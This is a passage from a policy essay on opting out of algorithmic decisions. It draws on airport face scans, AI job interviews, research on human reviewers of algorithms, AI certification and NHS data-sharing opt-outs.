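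These figures can't show how many passengers refuse, because the League publicised the right and travellers chose whether to reply. They are better evidence of what stops passengers from refusing. Among the 174 who hadn't asked, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the camera scanned them before they had the chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. Only eight gave none of these reasons.

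Refusing can be easy. One traveller in Las Vegas told the officer that the scan was optional, and the officer agreed, checked the traveller's licence and waved them through. But 27 people described extra manual screening after they opted out, which contributed to one of them missing a flight. Another 23 said officers had told them something false, such as that they would go "on a list". Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that an officer wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause a delay.

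A job applicant has more to fear from opting out than a traveller does, because she has to ask the employer she is trying to impress, while an airport officer will never see the passenger again. California bans retaliation against people who opt out, but an applicant would struggle to prove retaliation because most applicants are rejected anyway.

### When applicants could choose their interviewer

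Figures on refusal in hiring are scarcer, but one large experiment tested what applicants choose when asked. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups. One group had an interview with a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent by phone, and the third could choose.

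In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and made the hiring decision. The voice agent told applicants this at the start of the call. Applicants were therefore choosing only who would ask the questions.

Given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI interviewer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason, since applicants could book the AI sooner. The way the choice was offered also favoured the AI. If applicants didn't reply in time, the voice agent phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. These applicants had an obvious reason to choose the AI because they were already talking to it.

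When applicants could have a human interviewer without giving up the interview, 22% preferred one. Where the AI conducted the interviews, only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. An employer that counted only the people who ended the interview would underestimate how many prefer a human.

Applicants who chose the human also did better on the language and reasoning tests. In the earlier lending example, by contrast, riskier borrowers had more reason to avoid the score. The cases differ because these applicants couldn't avoid the tests, and the stronger ones may have expected to do well in conversation. Still, an employer that treated a request for a human as a bad sign would have been wrong about this group.

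Refusing the AI may not have been wise, however. Among applicants who had no choice, 9.73% of those who spoke to the AI got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those who spoke to a human, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. Those who spoke to the AI were also 17% more likely to get the job and still be in it a month later. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did. The latest version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

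Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study, but the random assignment and large sample make the main results hard to dismiss. The results may not apply to other jobs, because the interviews were short, structured and for entry-level work with very high turnover. A month is also a short time over which to judge retention.

The results also provide little evidence about hiring decisions made without a human. Under California's definition, recruiters who review each interview this carefully would probably take the whole system outside the rules on automated decisions. An applicant can be happy to answer a machine's questions without agreeing to let it reject her.

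Applicants can also refuse without telling anyone. In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the people invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview finished it. Some of the rest may have disliked the AI, while others will have lacked the time or lost interest in the job. An employer that sees only an unfinished interview can't tell the reason.

### Whether the human judge is better

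An applicant who opts out is judged by whatever method the employer offers instead, which is probably less accurate on average. The most relevant evidence is a 2013 meta-analysis by the psychologist Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, which pooled studies of hiring and college admissions. In each study, experts and a formula had the same information about the same people, such as test results and interview ratings. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance and the experts' at 0.28, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no relationship.

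The economist Bo Cowgill later ran a field experiment at a company hiring software engineers. Candidates an algorithm picked from résumés did better in interviews than those human screeners picked, and neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew how the candidates had been picked.

Both studies measured success imperfectly. Job performance usually meant a supervisor's rating, which can reflect the supervisor's prejudices, and an interview is also a human judgement. Neither study could show how rejected applicants would have done. Software that scores faces and voices is very different from a formula that adds up test results, so its vendors can't rely on evidence for the formula. Michigan's fraud software did much worse than the officials who worked alongside it.

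The comparison also depends on how much effort the human puts in. A recruiter who spends half an hour on a file may well beat a mediocre tool, but one who has 400 files to clear by Friday probably won't. California sets no standard for the process that replaces the software, so an employer could comply by sending everyone who opts out to the overloaded recruiter.

### Reviewers who defer and reviewers who override

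Appeals also depend on human reviewers. In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, so requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look safe without fixing it. He wanted agencies to show, before using a system, that it was appropriate and that the proposed oversight worked.

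Newer research mostly supports him. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but made the result worse when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when the system is weak, which is also when a claimant most needs one.

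Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, but a defendant can't choose to have one of them review the case. Jabarian and Henkel also cite work in which radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions.

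In hiring, the greater danger may be that people trust the AI too much. In a 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified applicants, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that favoured one race. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and other applicants about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preferences about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, but recruiters are often just as rushed.

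Human checks can still catch many errors. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments by Takano in which human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims in AI-written résumés, though some subtle errors remained. Checking a résumé is easier than reviewing a rejection, because someone can compare the résumé with the applicant's real record.

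### What a poor recruiter does to an opt-out and an appeal

A bad human alternative damages an appeal as much as an opt-out. In the earlier example, software wrongly rejects 120 of 1,000 qualified applicants and human screeners wrongly reject 200. Suppose a careful recruiter would wrongly reject only 100 and a hurried one 400. The table compares two arrangements. In the first, all 1,000 opt out and a recruiter judges them. In the second, they all accept the software, and everyone it rejects appeals to the same recruiter, who reads the file afresh.

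| The recruiter | Wrongly rejected if all opt out | Still rejected if all accept the software and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 24 |
| Hurried | 400 | 48 |

The hurried recruiter makes four times as many mistakes as the careful one in both columns. Applicants who opt out and get the hurried recruiter are far worse off than they would have been with the software.

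The appeal looks much better in every row because each applicant gets two chances. But the figures hold only if the recruiter recognises the people the software missed as easily as anyone else and isn't influenced by the software's score. If she upholds nine out of ten rejections because she trusts the score, 108 of the 120 stay rejected. An applicant who opts out avoids that risk, since the recruiter has no score to defer to. The figures also depend on everyone appealing, which most people won't do.

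An employer could fix part of this by hiding the score from the reviewer until she has reached her own view. This would cost little, though the reviewer would still know that the software had rejected everyone in her pile.

### Whether a certificate changes people's minds

How fair people think an algorithm is depends on the task and on the outcome. In a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, participants thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at assigning shifts, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Ruotong Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was biased against some groups.

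A human reviewer helps too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two 2026 studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. The studies measured how applicants felt about the employer, not whether the manager corrected mistakes, so an employer might gain goodwill from a reviewer who never changes a result.

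Real applicants may also be less suspicious than people who read about an imaginary company. In the Philippine experiment, applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, although they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. But only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and they knew that a human would still make the hiring decision.

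Certificates seem to reassure people as well. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high.

The choice of certifier matters. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 people in Britain about eight uses of AI, including social housing, policing, medical scans and mortgages. Each participant rated one kind of certifier from 1 (very much disapprove) to 7 (very much approve).

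| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial auditor | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Only the gaps between the government and the bottom two are large enough to rule out chance. Those gaps came from health and safety, and there was no clear preference in housing, pensions or finance. The study didn't cover hiring.

People thus approved of commercial auditors no more than they approved of companies that certify themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that participants didn't understand the difference. That may be right, but it is also reasonable to rate the two equally when the company chooses and pays the auditor, given how such auditors performed in Gujarat.

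Neither study asked people whether they would give up an opt-out for a certificate, and Blösser and Weihrauch measured approval partly because people often can't opt out. Even a score of 7 wouldn't establish who has the right to decide. If 90% of applicants trust a certified tool, the employer knows the tool is popular, but the other 10% haven't agreed to anything. Trust can also be misplaced. Three weeks before the factory fire in Karachi, the workers' families would have had good reason to feel reassured by the factory's safety certificate.

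If people distrust a good tool because it is unfamiliar, their distrust doesn't make it inaccurate or show that the employer has no right to use it.

### Refusals that put pressure on institutions

A right that few people use might still protect everyone if institutions learn from refusals that something is wrong, as Hirschman argued about exit. England offers the clearest case. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that nearly 1.3 million patients opted out of NHS data sharing in June 2021, up from 107,000 in May, and that officials planned to delay the new database again. In July the government dropped the start date and promised that patients who opted out later could have their data deleted, which the original plan had not allowed.

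Doctors and privacy groups were also putting pressure on ministers. But ministers could see the number of opt-outs rising fast, and each one, unlike a signature on a petition, limited the use of a patient's records for research and planning. Patients needed the other opt-out to stop their records from leaving the family doctor, and the number of those rose by only about a quarter in 2021, according to medConfidential.

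A more recent dispute shows that smaller numbers of opt-outs can achieve little. The NHS uses software from the American company Palantir to connect its data, under a £330 million contract. In August 2026 a health minister, James Frith, told a parliamentary committee that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, calculates that this is about 0.1% of the population. Frith blamed media interest rather than the programme, but worried that the government's ten-year health plan might fail "if patients stop sharing their data".

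Campaigners then tried the more direct route of legal objections to the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed them by the end of September. The government could have begun to end the contract in February 2027, but in November it decided to keep Palantir until March 2029. DAUK, a doctors' association that campaigns against the contract, calls this "a missed opportunity" in its statement *Palantir* (2026). The contract will end in 2029, but nothing shows that the objections caused this, and Palantir may be able to compete for the next one.

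Pressure of this kind also harms other research. The opt-out rate has stayed above 5% since late 2021, so many people who left over one abandoned database are still missing from other studies. Tazare and colleagues calculate that, in a study of ten million adults, the chance of detecting a change in a rare cancer would fall from 80% to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. That loss is small, and the bigger risk is that people don't opt out at random. If patients with anxiety and patients with cancer are both more likely to opt out, researchers could find a link between the two illnesses that doesn't exist.

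medConfidential replies that nobody has demonstrated any such harm. But researchers can't easily demonstrate it, because the records they would need are the ones patients have withdrawn. So the lack of evidence is weaker support for the opt-out than the group suggests, and equally weak support for officials who predict disaster.

At American airports, refusal has had no visible effect. The TSA used face scans at 16 airports in 2023 and at more than 250 by May 2025, and it plans to reach over 430, according to Buolamwini and colleagues. A passenger who refuses takes up a minute of an officer's time and perhaps ten minutes of her own, so the agency has little reason to change.

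Employers are somewhere between the two. If 22% of 10,000 applicants asked for a human, as in the Philippines, and each took half an hour at $40 an hour, the employer would spend $44,000, which it would certainly notice. It might then look for what was wrong with its software, but it could also cut the bill to $4,400 by giving those 2,200 people three minutes each. An opt-out pushes the employer to improve its software only if it can't skimp on the human alternative. An applicant who gets a quick rejection from a human can't tell whether the employer examined its software or just cut the time.
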